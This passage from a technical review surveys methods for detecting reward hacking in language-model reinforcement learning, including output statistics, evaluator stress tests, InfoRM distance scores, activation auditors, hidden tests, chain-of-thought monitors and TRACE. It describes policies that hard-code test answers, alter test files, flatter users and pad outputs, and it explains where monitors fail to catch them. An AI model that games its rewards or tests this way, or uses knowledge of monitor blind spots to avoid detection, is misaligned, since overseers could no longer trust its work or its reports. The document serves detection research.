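The run already generates rollouts, so a developer can compute simple statistics on them at every step with almost no extra compute. Examples include entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token, and diversity, which measures how much rollouts differ from one another. All of these statistics can show that the outputs have changed, but a healthy change can look the same as a hack.

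| Statistic | Hacks it can reveal | Healthy changes it can mistake for hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Padding; answers that run to the length limit | Fuller answers; longer working on hard problems |
| Formatting | Headings and bullet points that impress the judge | Structure that makes an answer easier to use |
| Repetition | Looping text; a stock exercise added to every answer | Code, tables and technical terms that have to recur |
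| Diversity | One template for every prompt | Agreement on the right answer or on a required format |
| Entropy | Collapse onto a few high-scoring phrases | Greater confidence as the policy learns the task |
| KL divergence | Outputs that the reference policy hardly ever produced | A new skill or style; rewording that does not affect quality |

The direction of a change in the outputs is also a poor guide to hacking. An alarm that triggers when solutions grow would have caught the policy that Rahman and colleagues saw splitting its work into tiny steps, but not the one that packed everything into a single step. An invented citation or a confident false claim may not change any statistic in the table.

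In the runs by Yang and colleagues, length and entropy did reflect the decline. Late in the ordinary science run, every answer reached the length limit. The policy's entropy averaged 0.295, compared with 0.347 when the researchers reduced the hacking by randomly leaving out some criteria at each step. These averages cover steps 300 to 600 because entropy at single steps was too noisy. The stronger judge's score had already peaked by then, so the averages do not establish that entropy would have given a warning in time.

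A sudden change in one of these statistics is therefore a good reason to read some outputs or run an expensive evaluation ahead of schedule. The comparison should use the same prompts each time, since harder questions can lengthen the answers even when the policy hasn't changed.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, try to distinguish useful formatting from formatting that merely impresses the judge. Their test rewrites an answer in several ways and measures how much each kind of rewriting lowers its score:

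1. The judge scores the original answer.
2. A program makes five versions with different formatting, for example by removing headings or turning paragraphs into bullet points. Their length stays within 5% of the original.
3. The program makes five more versions that keep the formatting but paraphrase the text or extract its key information.
4. Two automatic checks test whether each version has kept the original's meaning. One measures the similarity of the two texts, and the other estimates whether each implies the other.
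5. The judge scores the new versions. F is the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and C is the original score minus the average score of the reworded versions.

The test then calculates

G = F / (F + C + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that is meant to prevent division by zero. It raises an alarm if G exceeds 0.6, a threshold that the researchers chose on separate cases with human labels.

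A clear summary that people rated 7.9 out of 10 had an F of 0.08 and a C of 0.15. This makes G about 0.35, so there was no alarm. The judge gave 8.2 to a repetitive summary full of headings and bullet points, but people gave it only 5.1. Its F of 0.31 and C of −0.12 make G about 1.6, which raised an alarm.

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but in the second example it exceeds 1 because rewording raised the score. If C had been −0.40, G would have been negative and triggered no alarm, although the score depended on formatting just as much. An implementation would need a rule for negative values. C is also a weak measure of content, because a reworded version passes the checks only if it keeps the original meaning. C therefore mainly reflects the judge's sensitivity to wording and gives little information about how the judge would score a worse answer.

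The full system adds two detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 human-labeled language-model cases from four tasks and two judges. They report a precision of 74.2% (the share of alarms that were right) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of hacking cases that the system caught). However, the paper gives the same figures for summaries graded by GPT-4 alone. Other tables list the overall precision as 71.7% and recall as 75.2%, which are probably the safer estimates.

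The paper compares methods by F1, which combines precision and recall. The full system scored 0.734, against 0.534 for length alone, 0.565 for formatting features and 0.652 for a baseline based on KL divergence. Tracking the correlation with human scores without the stress test reached 0.694, so the stress test adds only 0.040.

The stress test's main weakness is that it often misses hacks that do not depend on formatting. In a separate test with 150 cases of each kind, the stress test alone caught 14% of confident false claims, 12% of answers that simply agreed with the user and 18% of invented citations. The correlation tracker caught 67–71% of them, but it needs new human scores during the run, which removes much of the saving from automatic monitoring.

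Akter and colleagues also report that alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline. In their main example, the correlation tracker raised alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4. But their protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms during them, so a developer following it would have received those warnings later. Calibration also assumes that the early checkpoints are healthy, which is false if the policy exploits the judge from the start.

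The paper's other results come from 15 simulated environments, including Atari games and robot-control tasks. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, precision was 78.4% and recall 81.7%. These figures come from six other detectors, so they do not test the rewriting idea or its equivalent for games. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same precision and recall for those six. The two detectors whose removal hurt performance most compare the proxy with the true reward, which is available in a simulator but usually not when training a chatbot.

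The detection errors in these environments resemble those made using output statistics. One false alarm went off when a simulated robot tried running backwards, a strategy that later led to a 12% improvement in energy efficiency. Useful exploration of this kind triggered 42% of the 50 false alarms the researchers examined. One missed case was a recommendation system that drifted gradually towards clickbait without crossing the threshold.

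Akter and colleagues also used the alarms to adjust the training of language models. At each checkpoint they tested a sample of outputs. If the system flagged more than 10% of them, they lowered the scores of the flagged outputs by 20%, varied the judge or filtered the data. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained model's answers rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. Extra computation without the detector raised this share by only 2.1 points, and extra filtering by 1.7. In the simulated environments, a combination of other countermeasures reduced hacking by 54.6% and performance by 9.1%.

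The gain for language models is encouraging, but it is unclear what produced it. In one table, the score penalty alone achieves the full 60.4%. In another, removing the variation of judges from the combined method reduces the result to 57.6%, even though the penalty remains. The controls also do not include a general penalty on heavy formatting, which might have worked as well without any detector.

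### When hacking is rare

The precision of any detector depends on how common hacking is. In the language-model experiments about 17.1% of cases were hacks, and the stress test had a false-positive rate of 6.2%, meaning that it flagged 6.2% of healthy cases. Suppose the recall of 78.6% and this false-positive rate stay the same while the share of hacked outputs changes. For 10,000 outputs, the results are:

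| Share of outputs that are hacked | Hacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | 1,344 | 514 | 72% |
| 5% | 393 | 589 | 40% |
| 1% | 79 | 614 | 11% |

Early in a run, when a warning would be most useful, perhaps 1% of outputs are hacked. At that rate, nearly nine out of ten alarms are false. Stricter checks on the rewritten answers reduce the false-positive rate to 3.1% and recall to 71.3%, but still only about 19% of alarms are correct when 1% of outputs are hacked.

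Developers can avoid judging outputs one by one by setting an alarm on the share of outputs flagged, like the 10% rule that Akter and colleagues used. With these error rates, the expected share passes 10% once about 5% of outputs are hacked. But the sample has to be large. If a developer tests 50 outputs per check, a healthy policy sets off a false alarm about 9% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 checks is 94%. With 500 outputs per check, that chance falls to about 1%. This calculation treats the errors as independent. If the policy starts using more headings for good reasons, many healthy outputs may be flagged at once and set off the alarm, and a larger sample will not prevent this.

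## Detecting hacking from the internal states of the reward model and the policy

A reward model turns each answer into several thousand numbers, called *activations*, and then reduces them to a single score. Two answers can therefore get the same score with very different activations. For example, one may score well because it is accurate and the other because it is long and tidy. This difference is lost in the score but may be detectable in the activations. The policy also has activations, which change as it learns to hack.

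A detector that reads activations can also check each rollout separately, which is most useful early in a run, when hacks are still rare. If 2% of rollouts contain a hack, benchmark accuracy falls by at most two points, which evaluation noise can easily hide. The detector could still pick out those rollouts if rollouts without hacks almost never produce the activations it looks for.

### What the information bottleneck compresses

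Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe a reward model named InfoRM that limits how much information about an answer can reach the score. Its encoder, a language model with an extra output layer, turns an answer x into a list of means μ(x) and a list of standard deviations σ(x), each with 128 or 256 entries. The model then draws a random vector

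s = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε

where ε is standard normal noise. A small second network, the decoder, computes the reward from s alone.

In theory, the encoder and decoder should maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the pair of answers in a comparison, S is their compressed representation, and Y is the label recording which answer people preferred. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours representations that predict the label, while the second penalises any further information they contain about the text.

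Neither term is practical to compute, so training uses a substitute. For each comparison it maximises

ln P(preferred answer wins) − β · (KL₁ + KL₂)

where P comes from the usual reward-model formula, and KL₁ and KL₂ measure how far the encoder's distributions for the two answers are from a standard normal distribution. Each entry of an answer's vector contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and incurs no penalty. An entry with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss after multiplication by the recommended β of 0.1. Guessing the label at random gives a prediction loss of 0.69, so an entry must noticeably improve prediction to be worth keeping.

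The substitute penalises all information about the answer, whether or not it is relevant to quality. This removes features that hardly predict the labels but can leave a bias that predicts them well. If labellers nearly always chose the longer answer, for example, the reward model would still retain information about length. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the bottleneck did help with length, and policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model. InfoRM also generalised better. With Llama2-7B as the base model, the two reward models were equally accurate on comparisons like those in their training data (about 74%), but InfoRM scored 68.7% on the outside test RewardBench, against 64.9% for the standard model.

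### Measuring distance from ordinary answers

To use InfoRM as a detector, a developer first samples answers from the reference policy and encodes them. The resulting vectors form a cloud with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The Mahalanobis distance D of a new answer from this cloud is given by

D² = (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)

Take an invented cloud with two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The point (2, 2) and the point (2, −2) are equally far from the centre by ordinary distance, 2.83. But in ordinary answers the two entries usually rise and fall together, so the second point is much stranger:

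- for (2, 2), D² = (4 + 4 − 2 · 0.8 · 4) / 0.36 = 4.4
- for (2, −2), D² = (4 + 4 + 2 · 0.8 · 4) / 0.36 = 40

If the cloud follows a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has entries. This gives a p-value, the probability that an ordinary answer lies at least this far out. With two entries the p-value is e^(−D²/2), or 11% for the first point and about two in a billion for the second. The detector flags answers with a p-value below 0.01. Miao and colleagues use the flagged share of a sample as their measure of how severe the hacking is, and name it the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP):

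MOP = number of answers with p < 0.01 / number of answers

A policy that has not changed should have a MOP of about 1%, but the baseline can differ because Miao and colleagues remap the vectors to make outliers easier to distinguish and discard reference answers far from the centre. Discarding these answers shrinks the estimated spread, which makes the remaining answers look more unusual. A developer should therefore measure the baseline on fresh answers from the reference policy.

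InfoRM can monitor a policy that is trained against a different reward model. Several experiments used it this way, only to encode the policy's outputs.

### How well MOP tracked hacking

Miao and colleagues trained four policies with PPO: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled answers to prompts from fifteen datasets and had GPT-4 label the hacked ones. For all four policies, the hacked answers lay far outside the cloud, while most other answers from the same trained policy stayed close to it. In runs with a standard reward model, MOP was low early in training and then rose sharply, and GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers less often in the later stages. With InfoRM as the reward model, MOP stayed low, although some hacking remained on prompts about harmful subjects.

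Detection depended on both the distance measure and the reward model. On one dataset with Llama2-7B, the Mahalanobis distance separated hacked answers from healthy ones, but Euclidean distance and cosine similarity did not. Many outliers in the activations of a standard reward model were not hacks, so a developer has to train a reward model with the bottleneck rather than apply the formula to an existing one.

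The evidence is mainly plots, which show a clear separation but give no precision or false-positive rate. It also does not establish how many steps of warning MOP would give before quality falls. The judge was a preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and the policies were small models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 looked only for heavy repetition, refusal of harmless requests and straying from the question. It would not have labelled an invented citation or a flattering answer as a hack, so a detector that missed both could still have matched the labels.

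Besides monitoring training with MOP, Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to end a run and to choose β, since MOP rose late in training when β was below 0.1. They also subtracted a multiple of D from the reward. With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with this distance penalty on 57% of helpfulness prompts, and the policy trained with InfoRM and a KL penalty on 13%.

### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

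A signal from the policy itself needs no special reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, compare the vector that enters the policy's final layer with the vector that leaves it. They add up the absolute values in each vector and define

energy loss = sum for the input − sum for the output

averaged over the tokens of the answer. An input of (3, −2, 1) and an output of (1, −2, 0.5), for example, give an energy loss of 6 − 3.5, or 2.5.

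In PPO runs with Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, energy loss rose gradually during training. It rose more for answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacks than for other answers. The labelling procedure was similar to the one in the InfoRM experiments, and people agreed with more than 95% of the labels. But the trained policies' answers without hacking also tended to have a higher energy loss than answers from before reinforcement learning. A rise alone therefore doesn't show that a policy is hacking, and a developer would need to fit a threshold to the particular model.

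Miao and colleagues explain the signal through the mutual information between prompt and answer. A policy that gives the same stock answer to every prompt has a mutual information of zero. They prove that

I(prompt; answer) ≤ E[(energy loss + α)²] / (2σ²) + ln √(2πσ²)

where σ is a positive constant and α is the average output sum minus the average input sum. They infer that, below a threshold of −α, a higher energy loss lowers the limit on how closely answers can depend on their prompts. Above the threshold the limit rises again, and they leave the effect there as an open question.

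The inequality supports the signal less than this suggests. By definition, α is minus the average energy loss, so the expectation is the variance of the energy loss. If training raises the energy loss of every answer by the same amount, α falls by that amount and the limit does not move. The inference works only if α stays fixed while energy loss rises. The measurements are better evidence. Answers with excessive energy loss depended less on their prompts, judging by how much harder each answer became to predict without its prompt. Miao and colleagues also found that most of the rise came from a shrinking output vector, and another of their theorems directly relates the size of that vector to how relevant an answer can be.

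The EPPO algorithm lowers the reward by an amount proportional to the change in energy loss since before reinforcement learning. With Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's answers on 59% of helpfulness prompts and those from PPO with a KL penalty on 11%. Against InfoRM, the margin was smaller, 40% to 21%.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

MOP and energy loss measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A detector can instead learn from examples of hacking. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, generate these examples by training one policy, the Hacker, to find errors in a fixed reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker trains with PPO on the reward

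R + λ ln A

where R is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5. It also has a KL penalty, which discourages gibberish. An answer that the Auditor considers certainly genuine costs the Hacker nothing, while one with A = 0.1 costs it 1.15 points.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are preferred answers from the comparison data that also pass a check specific to the task. Choosing the hacks is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. Beigi and colleagues rank them by

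S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares the direction from the rejected to the preferred answer in the reward model's activations with the direction from the rejected to the Hacker's answer, and is near 1 if they agree. Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker answers score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so that G is 1. If C is 0.2, S is 0.8 and the answer is a likely hack. If C is 0.95, S is only 0.05, because the answer seems to have gained its score in the same way as the one people preferred.

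As the Hacker finds new tricks, the Auditor trains on them, along with a store of up to 1,000 older examples that it had found difficult. In the second stage the Auditor is fixed, and an ordinary policy trains on the reward

R · A^γ

with γ set to 2 or 3. At γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula requires rewards that are never negative, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

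Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length and code gaming, such as hard-coding the outputs that a test expects. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training method | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
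| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| PPO with InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 | 36.1% |
| PPO after retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor hardly reduced useful performance. Helpfulness in the sycophancy test was 78.6, compared with 79.2 for plain PPO and 70.1 with the KL penalty, and the policy solved slightly more programming problems than after plain PPO. The comparison with the retrained reward model is the most informative, because both methods used the Hacker's answers. Better data therefore doesn't fully explain the Auditor's advantage, especially for code gaming.

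The Auditor detected hacks well but far from perfectly. On 500 genuine answers and 500 hacks, all with high rewards, its average A was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the hacks. The reward model's own averages were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.89. A stricter measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen genuine answer gets a higher A than a randomly chosen hack, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The Auditor's AUC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code gaming. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates of 4–9%, but a detector with these AUCs could not achieve such low rates on the same test, so it is safer to rely on the AUCs.

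Hacking spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one on sycophancy raised its code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detection transferred less evenly. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75–0.77, but the AUC was only 0.55–0.62 for transfer to or from code gaming.

The same pattern appeared when these Auditors adjusted the reward. The one trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, and the one trained on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. The sycophancy Auditor also lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, but the KL penalty in the second stage may explain most of this drop. In the main experiments with Llama-2-7B, PPO with a KL penalty lowered code gaming to 47.9% without any Auditor. A developer who wants to detect code gaming should train the Auditor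 on code.

The method requires access to the activations of a reward model that stays fixed during the run, and training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. Once A is part of the reward, the policy gains by raising it, so A is no longer an independent measure of hacking. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to remain reliable because it was trained against a Hacker optimized to evade it. A developer can test this by keeping a second detector out of the reward. The same precaution applies to penalties on distance or energy loss.

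### Monitoring the policy during generation

Activations are available before an answer is complete. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, tests whether they reveal hacking token by token. The method uses activations from the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer adds its results to. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, makes these activations easier to separate. A linear classifier then uses a weighted sum of the features to estimate how strongly each token is associated with reward hacking.

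The classifiers reliably distinguished hacking from harmless behaviour in several model families. They also worked on fine-tuned models they had not been trained on, with different mixtures of hacking and harmless behaviour. The signal often appeared early in the model's reasoning and persisted. When rewards were loosely specified, asking the model to reason for longer could strengthen the signal.

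An early signal would let a developer stop a suspicious rollout and save the remaining computation. But the experiments used models already fine-tuned to hack, and the classifier is intended for monitoring models after release. In a reinforcement learning run, the policy changes at every step, and the first hacks may be weaker than those in the classifier's training data or different in kind. A developer would need to test the classifier on saved checkpoints from an earlier run before relying on it.

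### When hacks are not outliers

MOP assumes that hacked answers are unusual and healthy ones are not. The second part is doubtful in reinforcement learning, which is supposed to change the answers. InfoRM computes its reward from the vector s alone, so to earn a higher reward from it, a policy must move its answers in the space where MOP measures distance, whether it does so by improving them or by hacking.

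Small shifts across many dimensions can trigger the detector. Suppose the policy learns a better style that shifts its answers by half a standard deviation along each of two independent dimensions. MOP then rises from 1% to about 2%. The same shift along each of 128 dimensions raises it to about 33%, because the small differences add up in D². Miao and colleagues found that healthy answers stayed near the cloud in their runs, but they were training a chatbot for general helpfulness and harmlessness. Training a new skill, such as long mathematical reasoning, might move healthy answers much further. One check is to encode good answers in the new style, written by people or a stronger model, and count how many the detector flags.

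The detector can also make the opposite error and miss a hack that resembles a good answer. If labellers could not tell a true claim from a convincing false one, truth did not predict their choices, and training did not push the bottleneck to preserve it. The true and false answers can then have nearly the same vector, so a distance computed from it will not separate them. The policies that Wen and colleagues trained became more convincing without becoming more correct, and the detector is likely to miss this kind of hack. It will also miss any fault that was already common in the reference policy's answers, since those answers define the cloud.

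The Auditor depends less on the assumption because it learns from examples of both kinds. Beigi and colleagues built a difficult test in which the genuine answers pointed away from the direction of human preference and the hacks pointed along it. The Auditor's average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, while a detector that used the direction alone fell from 0.64 to 0.43, worse than guessing. However, S is close to zero for a hack that follows the preferred direction closely, so few such hacks enter the Auditor's training data. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that these hacks, and faults in the preference data, may need other remedies.

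Internal detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. If A follows normal distributions with equal spread for genuine and hacked answers, an AUC of 0.82 means that a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate catches about 36% of hacks. When 1% of rollouts are hacks, only about 7% of the alarms are correct. At that precision, a developer could use the alarms to choose which rollouts to send to a stronger judge, but should not discard rollouts or end a run based on the Auditor alone.

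## Detecting hacking when models are trained on reasoning, code and graded rubrics

When a model is trained on code, mathematics or rubrics, developers can check for hacking more directly than by examining internal states. They can run extra tests on a program, read the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer, or search the training logs for a trick. Quality can also decline more suddenly. A flawed test suite may give full marks for an exploit that almost no rollout uses at first, and accuracy hardly changes until the exploit has spread.

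### How an exploit spreads

Suppose that one rollout in 10,000 contains an exploit and that training doubles the odds of an exploit every ten steps (both figures are invented). After about 67 steps the exploit appears in 1% of rollouts, and after another 66 it appears in half of them. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, but a developer who watches only accuracy notices nothing until the second half of this period, when accuracy collapses.

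The policy has to find the exploit before training can reward it. If one rollout in 10,000 contains the exploit, a training step with 128 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt has a 10% chance of including at least one. With 64 rollouts per prompt, the chance is 56%. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict before a run when detectable hacking will begin, found that more rollouts per prompt can make it begin earlier. Hacking also began earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orderings, possibly because honest solutions to hard problems are rare and compete less with the exploit. In GRPO, an exploit that is the only success among 16 rollouts has an advantage of 3.9, but this drops to 1 if seven honest solutions also succeed.

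Models learn the simplest exploits quickly. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model on mathematics problems with the correct answer planted in the prompt. When the prompt gave the answer directly, the reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. Disguising the answer as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12, delayed this, but the reward eventually reached nearly 1 for every version of the prompt.

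Other models learn to hack slowly. In the post *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes training Qwen 3 models on coding problems with deliberately flawed checks. The models hardly learned to exploit the flaws unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the plotted run, the gap between the results of the flawed check and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), by contrast, Qwen3-8B's rate of exploit-like solutions on a separate coding test rose from 3% after supervised fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. Developers therefore can't assume that hacking will be either sudden or gradual.

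### Hidden tests and altered test files

A hidden test checks the policy's programs without affecting their reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained coding models with a leaky evaluator and used a strict one only for auditing. Both pass rates are on the same scale, so the difference between them is a proxy gap that a developer can compute at any training step by running more tests.

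In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how well hidden tests and other direct detectors work on released models, not during training. They gave 154 hard programming problems to the coding agents OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents could read and edit the test files, but 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, were hidden from them.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Two contained hard-coded answers, three used rules of thumb that worked only for some inputs, and four were legitimate programs that each failed just one hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other rules of thumb, all from Claude Code, passed even the hidden tests because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Hidden tests drawn from the same collection as the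 visible ones are likely to share their gaps.

Some hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests. If a run rewards only programs that pass every test, these attempts get no reward, but they may be the first sign that the policy is looking for exploits. *hacktrace* (2026) labels shortcut attempts and successful exploits separately, so researchers can train a monitor to recognise either. EleutherAI found that many apparent hacks in its runs were just buggy programs that the flawed checks had failed to reject.

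A developer can also compare the test files before and after each attempt. This reveals tampering but misses hard-coded answers, which leave the files unchanged. It can also raise false alarms. Gemini CLI deleted the testing script in six cases, but its solution was correct every time, and Gabor and colleagues think the agent was cleaning up.

Their most effective detector was a language model that read the problem and the final program. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 made no errors and GPT-5 made one, a false alarm. But the comparison included only twelve confirmed hacks among 308 submissions. The researchers mostly reviewed submissions a detector flagged, so they may have overlooked hacks that every detector missed.

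The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex hard-coded the answers to four of these nine, compared with one of the other 145. The judges also made more errors on the nine faulty problems, partly because it was unclear what should count as a hack. Therefore, when a training run produces many hacks on the same problem, the developer should check whether an honest solution can pass its tests.

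### Reading the written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a second model can monitor this text for signs of cheating. Monitoring works best when the exploit requires reasoning. In the experiment with planted answers, a 72B monitor caught the policy when the hint required several steps of calculation, because the policy wrote those steps down. The monitor did much worse when the policy could copy the answer directly.

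Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested monitors on policies trained with deliberately wrong rewards. They used three tasks:

- The prompt set a word limit, and the reward favoured answers that exceeded it.
- The policy scored two answers that people liked equally, and the reward favoured the one from a Gemini model over the one from a Claude model.
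- The policy wrote a program, and the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests but not all.

For each task, they also trained a control model on the correct reward, using the same prompts. By the end of training, the three models trained on the wrong rewards hacked in 93–100% of rollouts on the first two tasks and 59–67% on the programming task. The control models hacked in 5% of rollouts on average. The monitor read the prompt and reasoning but not the answer, and flagged only 18% of the hacked rollouts on average.

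On the word-limit task, policies wrote up to three times the permitted length after reasoning about how to stay within it. The reward depended only on the final output, so the policies had no incentive to hide anything from a monitor. Yan and Hewitt propose that a policy mostly reasons about what the prompt asks for, while training changes what it produces. A word counter would have caught all of these answers. Developers who can check the output directly should do so, even if they also monitor the policy's reasoning.

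Yan and Hewitt improved the monitor's results by telling the policy what the reward favoured. A language model compared high-scoring and low-scoring rollouts and wrote a description of the reward, which the researchers added to the prompt during training. The policies began to mention the reward in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by an average of 0.24 on one scale from 0 to 1 and 0.42 on another. This makes hacking easier to see but doesn't stop the reward from encouraging it. A developer can also read the description and notice that the reward is wrong.

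### TRACE

Wang and colleagues developed a detector that does not depend on what the reasoning says. It is called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), and they presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It assumes that an exploit takes less effort than the task, so a hacking policy will be ready to give a rewarded answer long before its written reasoning ends. TRACE tests this as follows:

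1. Take a rollout and cut its reasoning off at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. At each point, make the policy give a final answer immediately. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers per cut.
3. Score these answers with the proxy reward and average the scores at each cut.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
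5. Flag the rollout if the area exceeds the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

The table gives invented curves for three rollouts that all end with a rewarded answer.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution to a hard problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Shortcut on a hard problem | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
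| Honest solution to an easy problem | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the first row an area of 0.25 × (0/2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1/2) = 0.275. With a threshold of 0.4, TRACE would pass the honest solution to the hard problem and flag the shortcut.

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on policies they had trained with planted loopholes. In mathematics, they either put the correct answer at the start of the prompt, where it looked like a problem number, or made the checker accept any negative number. In programming, they either included the solution in the prompt with a request not to use it, or rewarded any program containing the keyword `else`. To identify the real hacks, they replaced the leaked solution with a wrong one and looked for answers that then failed, or rescored the answers with a sound checker.

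In one problem, the policy had to work out how many carrots a horse could earn by jumping around a chessboard, and the planted answer was 0. The policy calculated a net gain of 2, then concluded that the horse would always pay more in rent than it earned, and answered 0. A monitor could easily mistake this for an honest correction. TRACE can detect such copying because the policy can give the planted answer well before it reaches the supposed correction.

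TRACE outperformed the reasoning monitors in every setting. Wang and colleagues report gains in F1 of over 65% against a 72B monitor in mathematics and over 30% against a 32B monitor in programming. In one test, they trained a 3B policy on prompts with hints and then tested it on prompts with and without hints. TRACE reached an F1 close to 1.0 in mathematics, where the monitor levelled off near 0.7, and 0.6 in programming, where the monitor scored less than 0.1. TRACE's F1 also exceeded 0.8 when only a quarter of the mathematics problems contained a hint, or when the checker was faulty for half of them.

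During training, the TRACE score rose sharply once a policy began to hack and stayed flat in a run without loopholes. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence changed in much the same way in both runs, so neither would have been useful for detecting the hacking.

These results don't establish how early TRACE would give a warning. In the mathematics test with the 3B policy, Wang and colleagues began measuring F1 only after hacking had lifted the policy's reward above that of an honest run. Hacks were also common in their test sets, so precision would be lower early in a run, when hacks are rarer. Newer monitors might do better than the 2024 Qwen2.5 models they used, but Yan and Hewitt's results suggest that simple exploits remain hard to find in written reasoning.

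Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for unknown loopholes. They divided rollouts into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare them. The model identified the planted answers at the start of the prompts. However, its instructions had told it that hacking cases typically had hints at the beginning, so this test is weak evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody expects.

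### When an easy problem looks like a hack

The third rollout in the table is honest, but its area of 0.85 is far above the threshold because the problem was easy and the policy could answer it correctly early on. Wang and colleagues expect their threshold to prevent many such errors, because the policy before reinforcement learning succeeds mainly on easy problems and its average already reflects them. This protection weakens if training makes many more problems easy for the policy.

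Training can also teach a policy to keep writing after it has found the answer, which raises the area without any hacking. Multiple-choice questions raise it too. With four options, guessing earns an average reward of 0.25 at every cut, so the area is at least about 0.25 even without reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much the area rises on problems known to have no loopholes and adjusting the threshold accordingly, but they did not test this.

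TRACE can also miss hacks. If the policy was already copying hints before reinforcement learning, the threshold will be too high. An exploit that takes as much reasoning as the real task will produce a curve that looks like that of a genuine solution. In one programming experiment, a 1.5B policy stopped writing any reasoning, so TRACE had nothing to truncate.

*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) proposes a variant that compares the early answers with the policy's own final answer, so it needs no reward. This could help when scoring requires a lot of resources. But an honest policy also settles on its final answer early on easy problems, so the variant has the same limitation there.

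### Planting biases in a judging model

To measure how promptly a detector works, researchers need to know when hacking began. In an ordinary run with a judging model they don't, because the true reward is unknown and the judge has many biases at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by planting one known bias in each run. Its training environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

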